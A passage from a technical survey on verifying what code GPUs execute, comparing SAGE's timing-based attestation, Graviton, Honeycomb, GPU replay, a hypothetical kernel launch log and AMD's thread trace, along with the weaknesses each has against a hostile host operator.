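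| Self-modification | 8,342 | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s / 47.0 s |
| Self-modification and an inner loop | 8,342 | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

Over 100 runs, the first version's time had a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The team set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. An uncompromised GPU would exceed this limit about once in 200 checks and would have to try again.

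The SAGE paper simulates an attack by adding a single instruction that does nothing. This slowed the checksum by 0.7 percent on average, and the fastest reported time was 0.4966 seconds, just 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. The paper concludes that an attacker cannot add even one instruction to the loop without detection.

That margin is thin, and the paper gives no standard deviation for the altered version. If it were the same as for the honest version, about 7 percent of altered runs would finish within the time limit. However, the verifier can repeat the check with new challenges. A real attack should also be slower than this simulated one, because redirecting memory reads would probably take several extra instructions.

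A more serious problem is that the attack test used a version without self-modification, which has no defence against memory-copy attacks. When the team added self-modification, the GPU kept executing the old instruction from its instruction cache. The only fix they found was to make the loop larger than the 128-kilobyte cache. The SMs then spent much of their time waiting for instructions, which left a quarter of the GPU's peak speed unused. The larger loop also has 8,342 instructions instead of 428, which makes one added instruction much harder to notice.

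The inner loop brought the GPU back to full speed, but checking the result took 8 minutes on the AMD processor and 39 minutes on the Intel one, which the team considers impractical. None of the four versions therefore combines resistance to memory-copy attacks with a fully occupied GPU and a reasonably quick check. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the instruction cache, since a similar one already exists for the data cache.

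SAGE's relative overhead depends on how long the user's kernel runs. In the preprint's test, multiplying two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, but the checksum that ran first took another 757 million. In the 2023 version's tests, copying data through SAGE took roughly 2.2 milliseconds longer per gigabyte, and launching through SAGE added less than 5 percent to the running time of kernels longer than 14.24 milliseconds. These figures exclude encryption.

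Many AI kernels are much shorter than that. The 181 kernels in Asad and Grunseid's text-generation test averaged 14 microseconds each when launched as a CUDA graph. SAGE may also have to repeat its check. The 2023 paper's overview shows one key protecting a series of commands, but its security analysis requires a new check before another kernel runs. If each kernel needs its own check, the checksums for those 181 kernels would take about 89 seconds.

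### The assumptions behind the time limit

The verifier has to know the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory architecture and clock speed. If the clock ran 1 percent faster than the verifier expected, the version with the added instruction would finish in about 0.493 seconds and pass. Ivanov and colleagues consider the assumption practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware and the attacker can change only software, but a regulator who suspects the machine's owner cannot rely on it.

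The attacker could also forward the challenge to a faster GPU. If that GPU is in the same machine, SAGE counters this by checking the most powerful GPU first and keeping control of it while checking the others. If it is elsewhere, SAGE relies on the network delay to reveal the attack. However, a GPU that is 10 percent faster would save 45 milliseconds on a half-second checksum, far longer than a network round trip inside a data centre. The paper proposes adjusting the number of iterations to make the network delay detectable, but this becomes harder as GPUs get faster.

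A verifier in another city could not measure the time precisely enough, so SAGE needs the enclave. The remote verifier attests the enclave through SGX and then trusts the result of its GPU check. SAGE therefore relies on a secret in the CPU, though it needs none in the GPU.

The time limit also gives little assurance if somebody can write a faster version of the checksum. In the preprint, Ivanov and colleagues argued that their code could not be optimised further because it already ran at the GPU's peak speed, but a GPU can run at peak speed on a computation that has a shorter equivalent. The 2023 paper drops this argument. It states that the design is meant to prevent optimisation, and that a provable guarantee would require a method that Gligor and Woo published in 2019. That method uses polynomials that provably cannot be evaluated any faster, and nobody had yet adapted it to GPUs.

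#### A trusted driver on a hostile machine

SAGE's threat model gives the attacker administrator rights over the host, including its operating system. Yet the preprint puts the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime in the TCB, though both run outside the enclave. An administrator can replace a driver, so the two assumptions are hard to reconcile. The preprint suggests moving an open-source driver into SGX but leaves this to future work.

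The 2023 paper no longer lists the driver and runtime in the TCB, but Ivanov and colleagues' slides for that year's conference talk still do, and the design still depends on them. SAGE keeps the user's code and data in memory that the GPU program allocates for itself, which CUDA's programming interfaces cannot access. But under the paper's threat model, the attacker can bypass those interfaces and read GPU memory directly over the bus, or map a user's memory into a channel they control. Such an attacker could wait until the checksum has passed and then change the decrypted kernel.

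The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) similarly classifies SAGE as needing no hardware changes but requiring additional support for attestation and for secure management of the GPU's resources. It gives the H100's security features as one example of such support.

SAGE must also keep other programs off the GPU while the user's kernel runs. In the preprint, the verification function was supposed to hold any threads the kernel did not need. The 2023 version instead requires users to write kernels that occupy the whole GPU, which many existing kernels do not.

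### What SAGE means by untampered execution

Ivanov and colleagues claim that after a successful check, the verifier knows that the user's kernel is unmodified, that the GPU has launched it, and that it runs untampered. The last claim depends on the direct launch and the protected memory, which are meant to stop interference from outside the kernel. The kernel can still go wrong because of its own input.

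For this reason, Lindenmeier and colleagues classify SAGE as a static check at load time. SAGE's checksum has already passed by the time a buffer overflow hijacks an intact kernel. The 2023 paper doesn't really contradict this, since its introduction notes that control-flow integrity would require a separate verification system.

SAGE's execution evidence is fresh because every check starts with a new challenge. The verifier also has an exact reference, since it can compute the checksum itself. But the evidence is incomplete because it contains no record of branches or warps. The GPU also doesn't sign anything, and a remote verifier gets only the enclave's attested result.

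### Timing checks on newer GPUs

SAGE's code has not kept up with NVIDIA's hardware. The repository *SAGE* (2022), published by SPCL, the team's laboratory at ETH Zurich, requires an A100 and CUDA 11. With CUDA 12, according to the repository, the program may occasionally hang or miss the expected run times. The last recorded change was in June 2023.

Ivanov and colleagues expected software attestation to remain useful once GPUs had hardware attestation. If a system used both, an attacker would have to defeat both, and the software check would still work if a manufacturer's key were stolen. More recent timing work covers newer GPUs, but it does not check which code they run.

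In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) use timed puzzles to estimate how busy a GPU is, even when neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. One of their tests fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, a challenger asks for a hash that depends on this data and on a fresh random number. If the owner has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When the team ran a 72-billion-parameter language model alongside the test, part of the data spilled out of GPU memory, and they could detect this from the delay.

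This gap is far larger than SAGE's 0.2 milliseconds, but the test only shows that the data is still in place. Monfared and colleagues state that their measurements do not prove correct execution, and they have not quantified the error rates. The test also occupies most of the GPU's memory, and their continuous puzzles slow down the user's work.

Timing can also help identify the hardware, which SAGE has to assume. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each SM takes to reach different regions of memory. On an H200, the SMs fall into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's side of memory takes 31 extra cycles. A B200 consists of two dies with 74 active SMs each, and crossing between them adds 30 cycles. A V100 shows no such split. A provider who bills for a B200 but supplies an older GPU would have to fake the B200's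 timing pattern.

An individual GPU's pattern is also very stable: on an RTX 5090, it typically varied by 0.09 cycles during six hours at full load. The method distinguished this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two GPUs of the same model can be told apart.

Their certificate includes a hash of the measuring program's source code, but the hash does not prove that the GPU ran that program. If the provider controls the host and can alter the program or its output, the customer still cannot verify what the GPU ran, which is the problem SAGE addresses.

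## Control of kernel launches in Graviton, Honeycomb and GPU replay

SAGE has no trusted component between a hostile driver and the GPU's memory. The research systems Graviton, Honeycomb and GPU replay each route kernel launches through a trusted component, which can establish which kernels run, in what order and with what inputs. None of them records the path a warp takes inside a kernel.

### Graviton's command processor

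Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) designed Graviton, a TEE for GPUs, before NVIDIA sold any confidential GPUs. They assume an attacker who controls the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor, and has physical access to the server. They trust the GPU chip and the memory inside its package, which an attacker would find extremely hard to tap.

Applications submit work to a GPU through channels, which are queues of commands. The GPU's command processor reads each queue and passes the commands to the parts of the chip that compute or copy data. On an ordinary GPU, the driver sets up the channels and writes the page tables, which translate a program's virtual addresses into physical ones. A malicious driver can therefore map a victim's memory into its own channel and change the kernel stored in that memory.

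In Graviton, the driver still chooses memory locations, but only the command processor can write the page tables.

1. The application and its CUDA runtime run inside a CPU TEE. The runtime sends a public key to the command processor, through the driver, and asks for a secure channel.
2. The command processor generates a channel key, encrypts it with that public key and returns it in a signed statement. The statement includes the firmware version and whether debugging is on. The GPU creates the signing key at boot and certifies it with a secret in its fuses.
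3. The runtime checks the statement and recovers the channel key. It encrypts every later command with this key and a counter. If the driver drops, repeats or reorders a command, the counters no longer match and authentication fails.
4. When the driver asks to map a page of memory, the command processor looks up the page's owner and refuses if it belongs to somebody else. It releases a protected page only with an authorisation computed from the channel key. The ownership table takes 12 megabytes on a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory.
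5. The runtime copies the kernel to the GPU in encrypted form. It then sends an encrypted launch command with the code's address, the grid settings and the parameters.

Graviton also adds a command that hashes a range of GPU memory. The runtime uses it to check the decryption kernel, which it must load unencrypted before it can send anything else securely. This command could be a building block for execution evidence, because it measures the code where the GPU will execute it. However, the result is authenticated with the channel key, which the runtime also holds. A remote verifier could not tell whether the GPU or the runtime had produced the result, so it would need a signature made with the GPU's own key.

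NVIDIA's CC mode has a similar defence against replay. Gu and colleagues report that each channel to a copy engine has its own counters, which advance after every encryption or decryption, so old ciphertext fails authentication. NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver runs inside the CVM and is part of the TCB, whereas Graviton assumes the driver is hostile.

#### Why Volos and colleagues had to emulate it

Outsiders cannot program the command processor of a commercial GPU, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands on an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black with an open-source driver. Their runtime translated each new command into a series of existing commands that wrote its contents to a register, 32 bits at a time, and raised an interrupt after each piece. Code on the host read the pieces, reassembled the command and carried it out.

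This setup made it possible to run real applications and estimate the overhead, but it could not test the design's security because the untrusted host did the work of the trusted command processor. The prototype also ran the application and runtime outside any CPU TEE.

The overhead was 17 percent for an image classifier, 26 percent for an option-pricing program and 33 percent for another neural network. Most of it came from encrypting and decrypting data and commands. The 17 percent figure rests on the assumption that a real command processor would have encryption hardware, which would cut the time to decrypt a launch command from 3 microseconds to about 30 nanoseconds. Without that assumption, training the classifier took 53 percent longer, because it launches many short kernels and each secure launch took an extra 9.2 microseconds in the emulation.

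### Honeycomb's check before launch

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) implements a GPU TEE without new GPU hardware. It uses an AMD RX6900XT, a consumer graphics card, and isolates applications partly by proving that each application's kernels cannot write outside that application's memory.

The application runs in a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for CVMs. A small monitor in the same virtual machine has higher privileges than the operating system, and only it can write to the GPU's command queues. A second monitor runs beneath the GPU driver in a separate virtual machine and prevents the driver from mapping one application's private memory into another's. Neither the driver nor the operating system has to be trustworthy.

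When the application loads a kernel, a validator examines its machine code. Mai and colleagues demonstrate the analysis on a kernel that fills an array with one value. In simplified form:

```
fill(base, n, b):
    tid = block * 256 + thread
    if tid < n:
        base[tid] = b
```

The compiled kernel has 17 instructions, and only one of them writes to memory. The validator works backwards from that instruction to find out how the kernel computes the address:

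address = base + 4 × (256 × block + thread)

The factor of 4 is the size of an array element in bytes. The validator can compute an upper limit for the formula only if each term has a limit, so the developer supplies *preconditions*. For this kernel, the preconditions are that the launch has 128 blocks of 256 threads and that base lies at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the application's private region.

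The largest possible address belongs to thread 255 of block 127. It is 4 × 32,767 = 131,068 bytes above base, and the write covers four bytes, so it ends before the region does. The value of n doesn't matter because the validator checks all 32,768 threads, including any that the if statement would stop from writing.

The compiled kernel reads the number 256 from memory. The validator can treat it as a constant only because no application kernel can change the region that holds it. Honeycomb protects the kernel's code and arguments in the same way.

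The validator also requires every branch to target a valid instruction, and it rejects indirect branches and self-modifying code. In the toy program, the ban on indirect branches would block the jump from C to B through an overwritten return address, because a jump to a stored address is an indirect branch. Honeycomb therefore enforces control-flow integrity inside the kernel, which Graviton does not attempt. However, Honeycomb does not record whether a permitted run went through B or C.

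#### Checks that remain at run time

The proof holds only if its preconditions are met, so the monitor checks the arguments against them at every launch. Matrix multiplication requires 41 range checks, which take about 0.04 microseconds.

Some addresses depend on data that is unavailable to the validator in advance. In a[b[i]], for example, the program reads the index into a from b. The developer has to add a check to the kernel for each such access. In one molecular simulation, these checks made the program 19 percent slower, mostly because of a single check in an inner loop. Moving that check to the outer loop removed the slowdown.

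Neural networks needed few checks because their main operations access memory in regular patterns. The language model BERT needed none, and training NanoGPT, a small version of GPT, needed 44, in sorting kernels that took less than 0.02 percent of the running time. The preconditions took more work. NanoGPT needed 1,529, and the team wrote a script to generate those for the matrix kernels. Developers also had to rewrite some code because the compiler had optimised it into forms the validator did not recognise.

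#### What it costs and what a verifier learns

Honeycomb's trusted computing base has 82,738 lines of code by the paper's count, including 12,299 for the validator and 50,864 for the Rust runtime. The relevant parts of Linux and its AMD driver are about 18 times larger.

BERT ran 2 percent slower and NanoGPT showed no slowdown, although the paper's abstract reports a slowdown of about 2 percent for both. Across all 23 test applications, the results ranged from 11 percent faster, because of a simpler driver, to 27 percent slower. Validating all of NanoGPT's kernels took 162 milliseconds and was done once, at load time.

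The slowdown is greater for short kernels. Launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13. An extra 12 microseconds per launch would add about 2.2 milliseconds to the 181-kernel text-generation step that Asad and Grunseid measured, unless the GPU had other work in the meantime.

The prototype is not a complete defence either. Mai and colleagues had not yet enabled SEV-SNP for the virtual machine that contains the driver. AMD publishes no specification of how the card should start up, so they recorded a normal start and made the monitor enforce the same sequence. They also found five bugs in AMD's driver, and its developers have since fixed them.

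A remote verifier can attest the application's monitor as part of its virtual machine, and authenticate the other monitor through a key pair. The verifier then knows that only validated kernels can run, but not which ones ran. A hijacked application could still launch the wrong validated kernel, or the right ones in the wrong order, as long as the preconditions held. Every launch goes through the monitor, so it could keep a signed list of launches, but Honeycomb does not include this feature.

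### Recording a workload once and replaying it

TrustZone can already reserve a phone's GPU for its secure world, but the runtime for Arm's Mali GPUs is a 48-megabyte program and the driver has 45,000 lines of code. Putting both in the secure world would greatly enlarge the TCB.

*GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021) needs the full GPU software only for a workload's first run. It records everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU during that run. A small program, the replayer, can then repeat the exchange with new input data. The replayer for TrustZone has about 1,000 lines of code.

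The driver submits work to the GPU as jobs, and a job can contain several smaller ones. A recorder inside the driver captures:

- every relevant access to the GPU's registers, through which the driver configures the GPU and starts jobs;
- the contents of GPU memory just before each job starts, including the machine code, the GPU's commands and the page tables;
- the interrupts that tell the CPU when a job has finished.

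The recording normally holds the address of the input but not its value, so the replayer can put new data there. Mali's runtime does not expose this address, so the recorder finds it by supplying random input and searching the GPU's memory for the same values. A recording of AlexNet, an image classifier, contained 45 jobs and 8,542 register accesses and took up 3.8 megabytes, or 0.2 megabytes compressed.

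The replayer resets the GPU, restores the memory contents, inserts the input and repeats the register accesses in order. If the GPU responds differently in a way that matters, the replayer reports an error and starts again. Park and Lin replayed two networks 1,000 times each while other programs competed for memory and processor time. They found differences only in how long jobs took and how often the CPU had to check a register before its value changed.

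These checks confirm that the GPU passed through the same visible states as before. They cannot detect errors that the ordinary driver would also miss, and they do not show what happened inside a job.

#### Where the recording comes from

A recording has to come from a trusted machine with the right GPU, and smartphones use about 80 different GPU models. *Safe and Practical GPU Computation in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2023) solves this with a cloud service that runs the GPU software but has no GPU. The service forwards each register access to the phone's own GPU, which the secure world has isolated, and records the response. It then signs the recording, and the phone checks the signature before replaying the recording.

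Replay took 25 percent less time on average than normal execution outside TrustZone, because it skips most of the GPU software. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021), an earlier version of the work, shows that small networks speed up the most. A handwriting recogniser took 4.8 milliseconds instead of 15.2, while the much larger VGG16 took 365 milliseconds instead of 372.

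#### Why changing workloads are hard

Each recording contains a fixed sequence of jobs. If a program chooses its next job based on an earlier result, developers have to record each alternative separately and let code on the CPU choose between them. For training, they can record one iteration and let the CPU decide whether to repeat it. Branches inside a job don't need separate recordings because the memory dump includes all of the job's code, but this also means the recording doesn't show which branch the GPU took.

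A recording also fixes the size of each buffer and the kernels that process it. Mai and colleagues note that AMD's matrix library selects different kernels for different matrix sizes. A chatbot that receives prompts of varying length would therefore need many recordings or have to pad every prompt to one of a few standard lengths.

Replay also runs one job at a time and does not share the GPU while running. On a Mali GPU, submitting jobs one at a time made six networks only 4 percent slower on average, but a data-centre GPU may serve many requests at once. To replay a recording from a small Mali GPU on a larger model, Park and Lin had to change the page-table format, a memory setting and the assignment of processor cores.

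Park and Lin tested only GPUs that share a chip with the CPU. They expect the idea to work on separate graphics cards too, but with more complex interactions, less predictable behaviour and larger memory dumps.

For a workload that never changes, a signed recording would give a verifier a precise reference, since it contains all the code and launch settings. Park and Lin designed replay to protect computation on the phone, not to report on it. To provide evidence, a replayer would also have to sign a statement naming the recording, the input and the verifier's challenge.

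### A launch log for four kernels

A launch log would suit programs that change too much for replay. The following example is an illustration and does not describe an existing system. Suppose that part of a neural network consists of four launches:

| Counter | Kernel | Thread blocks | Threads per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalise | 4,096 | 256 |
| 2 | Multiply | 1,024 | 128 |
| 3 | Activate | 4,096 | 256 |
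| 4 | Multiply | 1,024 | 128 |

A trusted component starts a hash chain from the verifier's nonce and extends it at each launch. K stands for the hash of a kernel's machine code:

```
L0 = H(nonce)
L1 = H(L0 ‖ 1 ‖ K_normalise ‖ 4096 ‖ 256)
L2 = H(L1 ‖ 2 ‖ K_multiply  ‖ 1024 ‖ 128)
L3 = H(L2 ‖ 3 ‖ K_activate  ‖ 4096 ‖ 256)
L4 = H(L3 ‖ 4 ‖ K_multiply  ‖ 1024 ‖ 128)
```

The component then signs the nonce, the final counter and L4. A verifier who knows the expected launches can check L4 directly. If the number of launches depends on the input, the verifier also needs the list of entries and must decide whether the sequence is acceptable.

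If an attacker replaced Activate with another genuine kernel, L3 and L4 would change. Swapping two different launches or halving the number of threads would also change the result. If the program stopped after three launches, the signed counter would be 3. An old report would contain the wrong nonce.

The chain alone fixes the order of the entries but doesn't prove that every launch has one. A skipped entry would leave a gap only if the GPU itself advanced the counter at each launch.

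Each entry takes 64 bytes: 32 for the kernel's hash, 24 for the full launch dimensions and 8 for the counter. At the 28,000 launches per second in Asad and Grunseid's test, the list would grow by about 1.8 megabytes per second.

#### What the log would miss

If a buffer overflow in the first Multiply kernel redirected its threads to other code, all four entries would stay the same. Detecting the redirection requires evidence from inside the kernel, so WarpGuard combines its launch records with traces of each kernel's control flow.

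The log also omits the data, so an attacker could point Multiply at different model weights without changing its code or dimensions. Adding the arguments to each entry would reveal the changed address, but not whether someone had overwritten the weights in place.

Even the code could change after the component hashed it, since NVIDIA GPUs can execute code from writable memory. The component would have to either hash the code in GPU memory immediately before each launch and prevent changes until the kernel finished, or hash it once and keep it in memory that kernels cannot write to, as Honeycomb does.

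A launch entry also does not prove that the kernel finished, so the component would have to record completions separately. Programs that use several CUDA streams (independent queues of work) have no single correct launch order. Graviton gives each stream its own channel and counter, and a log could similarly keep one chain per stream.

#### Which component could compute it

The component that logs kernel launches must be able to observe every launch, be outside the application's control and have access to a trusted signing key. CUDA's user-mode driver can observe the launches, but it runs as part of the application, so a hijacked application could make it skip log entries. Developers outside NVIDIA could modify the company's open kernel-mode driver, but Gu and colleagues found that kernel launches are not visible to that driver.

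Honeycomb's monitor comes closer because it controls the command queues, the application cannot tamper with it, and the virtual machine's attestation covers it. To build an equivalent for an NVIDIA GPU, developers would need a way to intercept launches that currently pass through closed software.

The command processor is the most direct choice because it reads the settings of every launch. In Graviton's design it also holds the private attestation key, so it could both compute the chain and sign the result. On a current NVIDIA GPU, it could instead send each entry to whichever processor manages an extendable measurement slot. Only NVIDIA could make that change, since it controls the firmware and hardware.

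## AMD's thread trace, a hardware record of executed instructions

A launch log does not show what happens inside a kernel, so a verifier also needs a record made while the kernel runs. AMD's GPUs have a hardware feature called thread trace that can record the instructions a wave (AMD's equivalent of a warp) executes. It is similar to the trace units in CPUs, although people often say that GPUs have nothing like them. AMD's *Using thread trace* lists the exact execution path of a wave and nearly cycle-accurate timing among thread trace's features.

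AMD intends thread trace for performance work. It supports the feature on its Instinct MI200, MI300 and MI350 data-centre accelerators and on Radeon graphics from RDNA2 onwards. The hardware can trace only a small part of the GPU in detail at once, and the software that launches the kernels controls what gets traced.

### How a trace starts

AMD's counterpart to the SM is the compute unit (CU). Each CU of an Instinct GPU contains four SIMDs, which execute the waves' instructions. A group of CUs forms a shader engine. Recent Radeon GPUs pair their CUs into workgroup processors (WGPs).

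AMD's *SQ Thread Trace (SQTT) workflow with AQLprofile* (2026) describes how its profiling library traces one kernel:

1. The library intercepts the launch before it reaches the GPU.
2. It sets up an output buffer and generates command packets that start and stop the trace.
3. It submits the start packet, the kernel and the stop packet to the GPU's queue, in that order.
4. When the kernel has finished, the library collects the buffer and decodes it.

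Code by AMD and Valve (2020) in Mesa, an open-source collection of graphics drivers, shows what the start packets do. For each shader engine, the packets write the buffer's size and address into the GPU's registers. They then select a CU or WGP, its SIMDs and the kinds of events to record, and finally switch on the trace. After the stop packets, the driver waits for the hardware to finish writing, then copies back the hardware's write position and status.

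The buffer is in GPU memory, and all traced shader engines share it. AMD gives 96 megabytes as a typical size and allows up to 2 gigabytes.

### What the trace contains

AMD's *rocprofiler-sdk/experimental/thread-trace/trace_decoder_types.h Source File* defines the records that come out of the decoder. The main ones are as follows.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Wave start or end | Time, the kernel's entry address, CU, SIMD and the wave's slot |
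| Instruction | Category, address, time of the first attempt to execute it, cycles spent stalled, total duration |
| Wave state | Idle, executing, waiting or stalled, and for how many cycles |
| Counters | Four performance counter values with their time and CU (Instinct only) |
| Program data | A value that the kernel itself wrote into the trace |

The instruction records are detailed enough to find delays in single lines of code. In AMD's sample output, the traced waves executed one load instruction 48 times. Those executions took 276 cycles in total, including 96 during which the hardware could not issue the instruction.

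Besides the trace, profiling software has to give the decoder the load address of each *code object*, and the code object itself, which is a compiled binary that the application has loaded onto the GPU. The decoder then gives each instruction an address within a code object. AMD's *ROCprof Trace Decoder and thread trace APIs* warns that this can fail if the trace starts mid-kernel, because the decoder may lack the context to find the addresses. The hardware therefore probably does not write a full address with every instruction, and the decoder follows the binary from a known point, much as Intel's decoder does on a CPU.

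Until 2026 the decoder was closed source, so a verifier would have had to trust AMD's interpretation of the raw data. In May, AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.13.0 release notes* (2026) announced an open-source version. ROCm is AMD's software platform for GPU computing. A verifier can now inspect the decoder, compile it and run it independently of the machine's operator. In November, AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) reported that the decoder's Python interface had been added to the standard installation and that tracing was more reliable for applications with many GPUs or processes.

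### Following a wave through a loop

One example is a kernel that repeats an addition three times. Its scalar instructions work on one value for the whole wave, and its vector instructions work on separate values for each thread.

```
0x00   scalar:  counter = 3
0x04   vector:  x = x + y
0x08   scalar:  counter = counter - 1
0x0C   scalar:  compare counter with 0
0x10   branch:  if counter is not 0, jump to 0x04
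0x14   end
```

AMD's decoded format has separate categories for a branch that the wave takes and one that it does not. In simplified form, the trace of one wave is:

| Events | Addresses |
|---|---|
| Wave starts | 0x00 |
| Scalar | 0x00 |
| Vector, scalar, scalar, branch taken | 0x04, 0x08, 0x0C, 0x10 |
| Vector, scalar, scalar, branch taken | 0x04, 0x08, 0x0C, 0x10 |
| Vector, scalar, scalar, branch not taken | 0x04, 0x08, 0x0C, 0x10 |
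| Wave ends | 0x14 |

A decoder can rebuild this path from the entry address and the binary. It steps through the instructions in order, goes back to 0x04 after each taken branch, and continues to 0x14 after the branch the wave does not take. If an attacker changed the counter from 3 to 5, the trace would contain four taken branches instead of two. Every jump would still be legal, but a verifier who expected three additions would notice the change, as with the syringe pump's motor loop in C-FLAT.

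Thread trace records arithmetic as well as branches, so it produces much more data than a CPU trace unit. Intel Processor Trace would need about three bits to record this loop's branches. Each instruction takes 32 bytes in AMD's decoded format, so the 13 instructions before the end take 416 bytes.

#### Branches on which threads disagree

All threads in the example share one counter, so the wave never diverges. When a wave diverges, a verifier also needs the active mask, but the decoded instruction record has no field for it. A trace of the earlier eight-thread example would show that the wave ran both the privileged command B and the ordinary command C, but not which threads ran each. A verifier could confirm that the wave stayed within the CFG but could not tell whether an ordinary user's thread had executed B.

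As a partial remedy, a compiler could use the instructions that write program data into the trace, inserting one after each point where threads may diverge to record the current active mask. This would add a few instructions per branch. However, a hijacked kernel could write a false mask, so this part of the record would be only as trustworthy as the kernel. ROCm 10.2 also added a metric for the percentage of active threads at each instruction, but it relies on periodic sampling and does not cover every execution.

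#### Jumps to computed addresses

Indirect branches, which return-address attacks redirect, are harder to follow. An exact path would have to include their targets, but AMD's guides do not explain how the raw trace identifies them.

If the wave jumps to code outside every registered code object, the decoder cannot give the instructions an address. According to AMD's *Thread trace*, it then reports that its reconstruction is incomplete. A verifier could treat this as a sign of injected code, but it can also happen harmlessly, because ROCm launches some kernels of its own and does not always report their code objects. The verifier would need those binaries as well to avoid false alarms.

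If the hardware has traced a wave from start to end, the decoder can recover the outcome of every ordinary branch, but not the path each thread takes when the wave diverges.

### How much of the GPU a trace covers

Instruction records come from only one CU or WGP in each traced shader engine. On Instinct GPUs, the trace can include all four SIMDs of that CU. On Radeon GPUs, it covers only one SIMD, as also documented in a second Mesa file by AMD and Valve (2020).

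The MI300X has 304 active CUs in 32 shader engines. Tracing every shader engine would therefore cover 32 CUs, about a tenth of the GPU. AMD strongly recommends tracing only one shader engine at a time to avoid losing data, which reduces coverage to one CU in 304, or 0.3 percent.

A small kernel may place no waves on the chosen CU, and the trace then contains no instructions. AMD suggests launching more waves, choosing another CU, or blocking the kernel from all CUs except the traced one. The last option would give a nearly complete record of a kernel on an MI300X, but would leave the other 303 CUs idle.

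The start and end records are less restricted, since they cover waves throughout a traced shader engine. Developers can keep these records and switch off instruction detail. An Instinct wave has 64 threads. The Normalise kernel from the launch log example has 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, so it should produce 16,384 wave starts. If the trace covered all shader engines without loss, a verifier could check the launch dimensions in the log against this count. The entry addresses would also show which kernel the waves belonged to.

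#### Launches without a trace

By default, AMD's profiler traces only the first launch of each kernel. Neural networks use the same few kernels repeatedly, so an attacker could avoid the trace by interfering only with later launches. Developers can select additional launches to trace, including consecutive ones.

Tracing also changes how the program runs. When the profiler traces individual launches, it stops the traced kernels from overlapping with one another, and it can do the same for all kernels. A separate mode traces the whole device independently of launches, but it may start mid-kernel and miss context the decoder needs.

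#### When the buffer fills

AMD warns that thread trace tends to produce gigabytes of data per second, while the decoder processes megabytes per second. At one gigabyte per second, a 96-megabyte buffer would fill in about a tenth of a second, and the largest allowed buffer in two seconds. AMD therefore advises developers to save the raw data and decode it after the application finishes.

The hardware drops data when the buffer overflows or the trace exceeds the available memory bandwidth. AMD cautions that parts of such a trace may be missing or unreliable. The decoder reports the loss, so a verifier can reject the trace.

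Newer AMD GPUs have a counter for dropped trace bytes, but according to AMD and Valve it can be above zero even when the buffer still has room. Their driver ignores the counter on these GPUs and instead treats the trace as incomplete if the hardware has written up to the end of the buffer. This is sensible for a profiler, but a verifier would also need to know about data lost to insufficient bandwidth while the buffer still had space.

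As AMD ships it, thread trace is therefore incomplete for almost any real job, though it can come close to complete for a single short kernel that runs on one CU.

### Who can switch off or edit a trace

The trace depends on packets in the same queue as the kernels, so software that controls the queue can leave those packets out. AMD also lets the application pause and resume tracing with two function calls. In AMD's example, the trace contains two computing kernels but omits the setup kernel before them and the cleanup kernel after. A hijacked application could use the same calls to hide a kernel.

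An attacker with access to the packets could also keep the trace running but turn off the instruction events. Mesa's driver leaves these out when a developer has not asked for instruction timing, to reduce the amount of data. The attacker could instead select a different CU or point the hardware to another buffer.

After the run, the profiler saves the raw trace and the code objects as ordinary files. AMD's guides describe no signature on these files and no safeguard against a kernel overwriting the trace buffer in GPU memory. An operator could edit the trace, submit one from an earlier run or pair it with a different binary. The trace can include real-time clock readings, but these do not prove to a verifier that it is fresh, because anyone who can edit the file can change them. Thread trace therefore fails the tests of protection, signature and freshness.

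Thread trace does better on the remaining test, since a verifier with the correct binaries can check each traced wave's path against a control-flow graph. Each wave has its own list of instructions, so differences in the order the GPU schedules waves would not cause false alarms. The slow decoder limits how much a verifier could check this way.

#### Tracing and attestation

AMD's guides to thread trace do not mention attestation or a confidential-computing mode, so it is unclear whether tracing would keep working in such a mode. Even if it did, a signed report on a GPU's firmware would identify the firmware but would not authenticate a trace that software saves as an unsigned file, because nothing would connect the file to the report.

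The two features also conflict, because a list of executed instructions with cycle timings could reveal far more than the performance counters that NVIDIA disables in CC mode. A GPU that offered both would have to encrypt the trace for the verifier.

#### A trusted component in front of the queue

Extending Honeycomb might fix the problem of control without new hardware. Mai and colleagues built it on an RX6900XT, an RDNA2 GPU that supports thread trace. Its monitor already controls the GPU's command queues, so it could place trace packets around every launch and keep the trace buffer in memory that the application's kernels cannot write to. It could then sign a hash of the raw trace together with the kernel's hash and the verifier's challenge. Mai and colleagues did not build this, and the monitor would first need support for the trace packets and their registers.

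The signed trace would still cover only a sample of the waves. Suppose that a similar monitor on an MI300X picked one CU at random for each launch, and that the GPU spread thread blocks evenly over its 304 CUs. If an attack affected one thread block, the trace would include that block with a probability of 1/304. If it affected 1,000 blocks, placed independently, the chance of catching at least one would be

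1 − (303/304)^1000 ≈ 96 percent.

The monitor would have to keep its choice of CU secret, because a kernel on an AMD GPU can read which CU it is running on. Malicious code that knew which CU was being traced could behave normally there and do its damage on other CUs. Random tracing would be useful against large-scale changes to a workload, such as a different kernel running across the whole GPU, but would offer little protection against an attack on a single thread.

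### Intel GPUs and Google's TPUs

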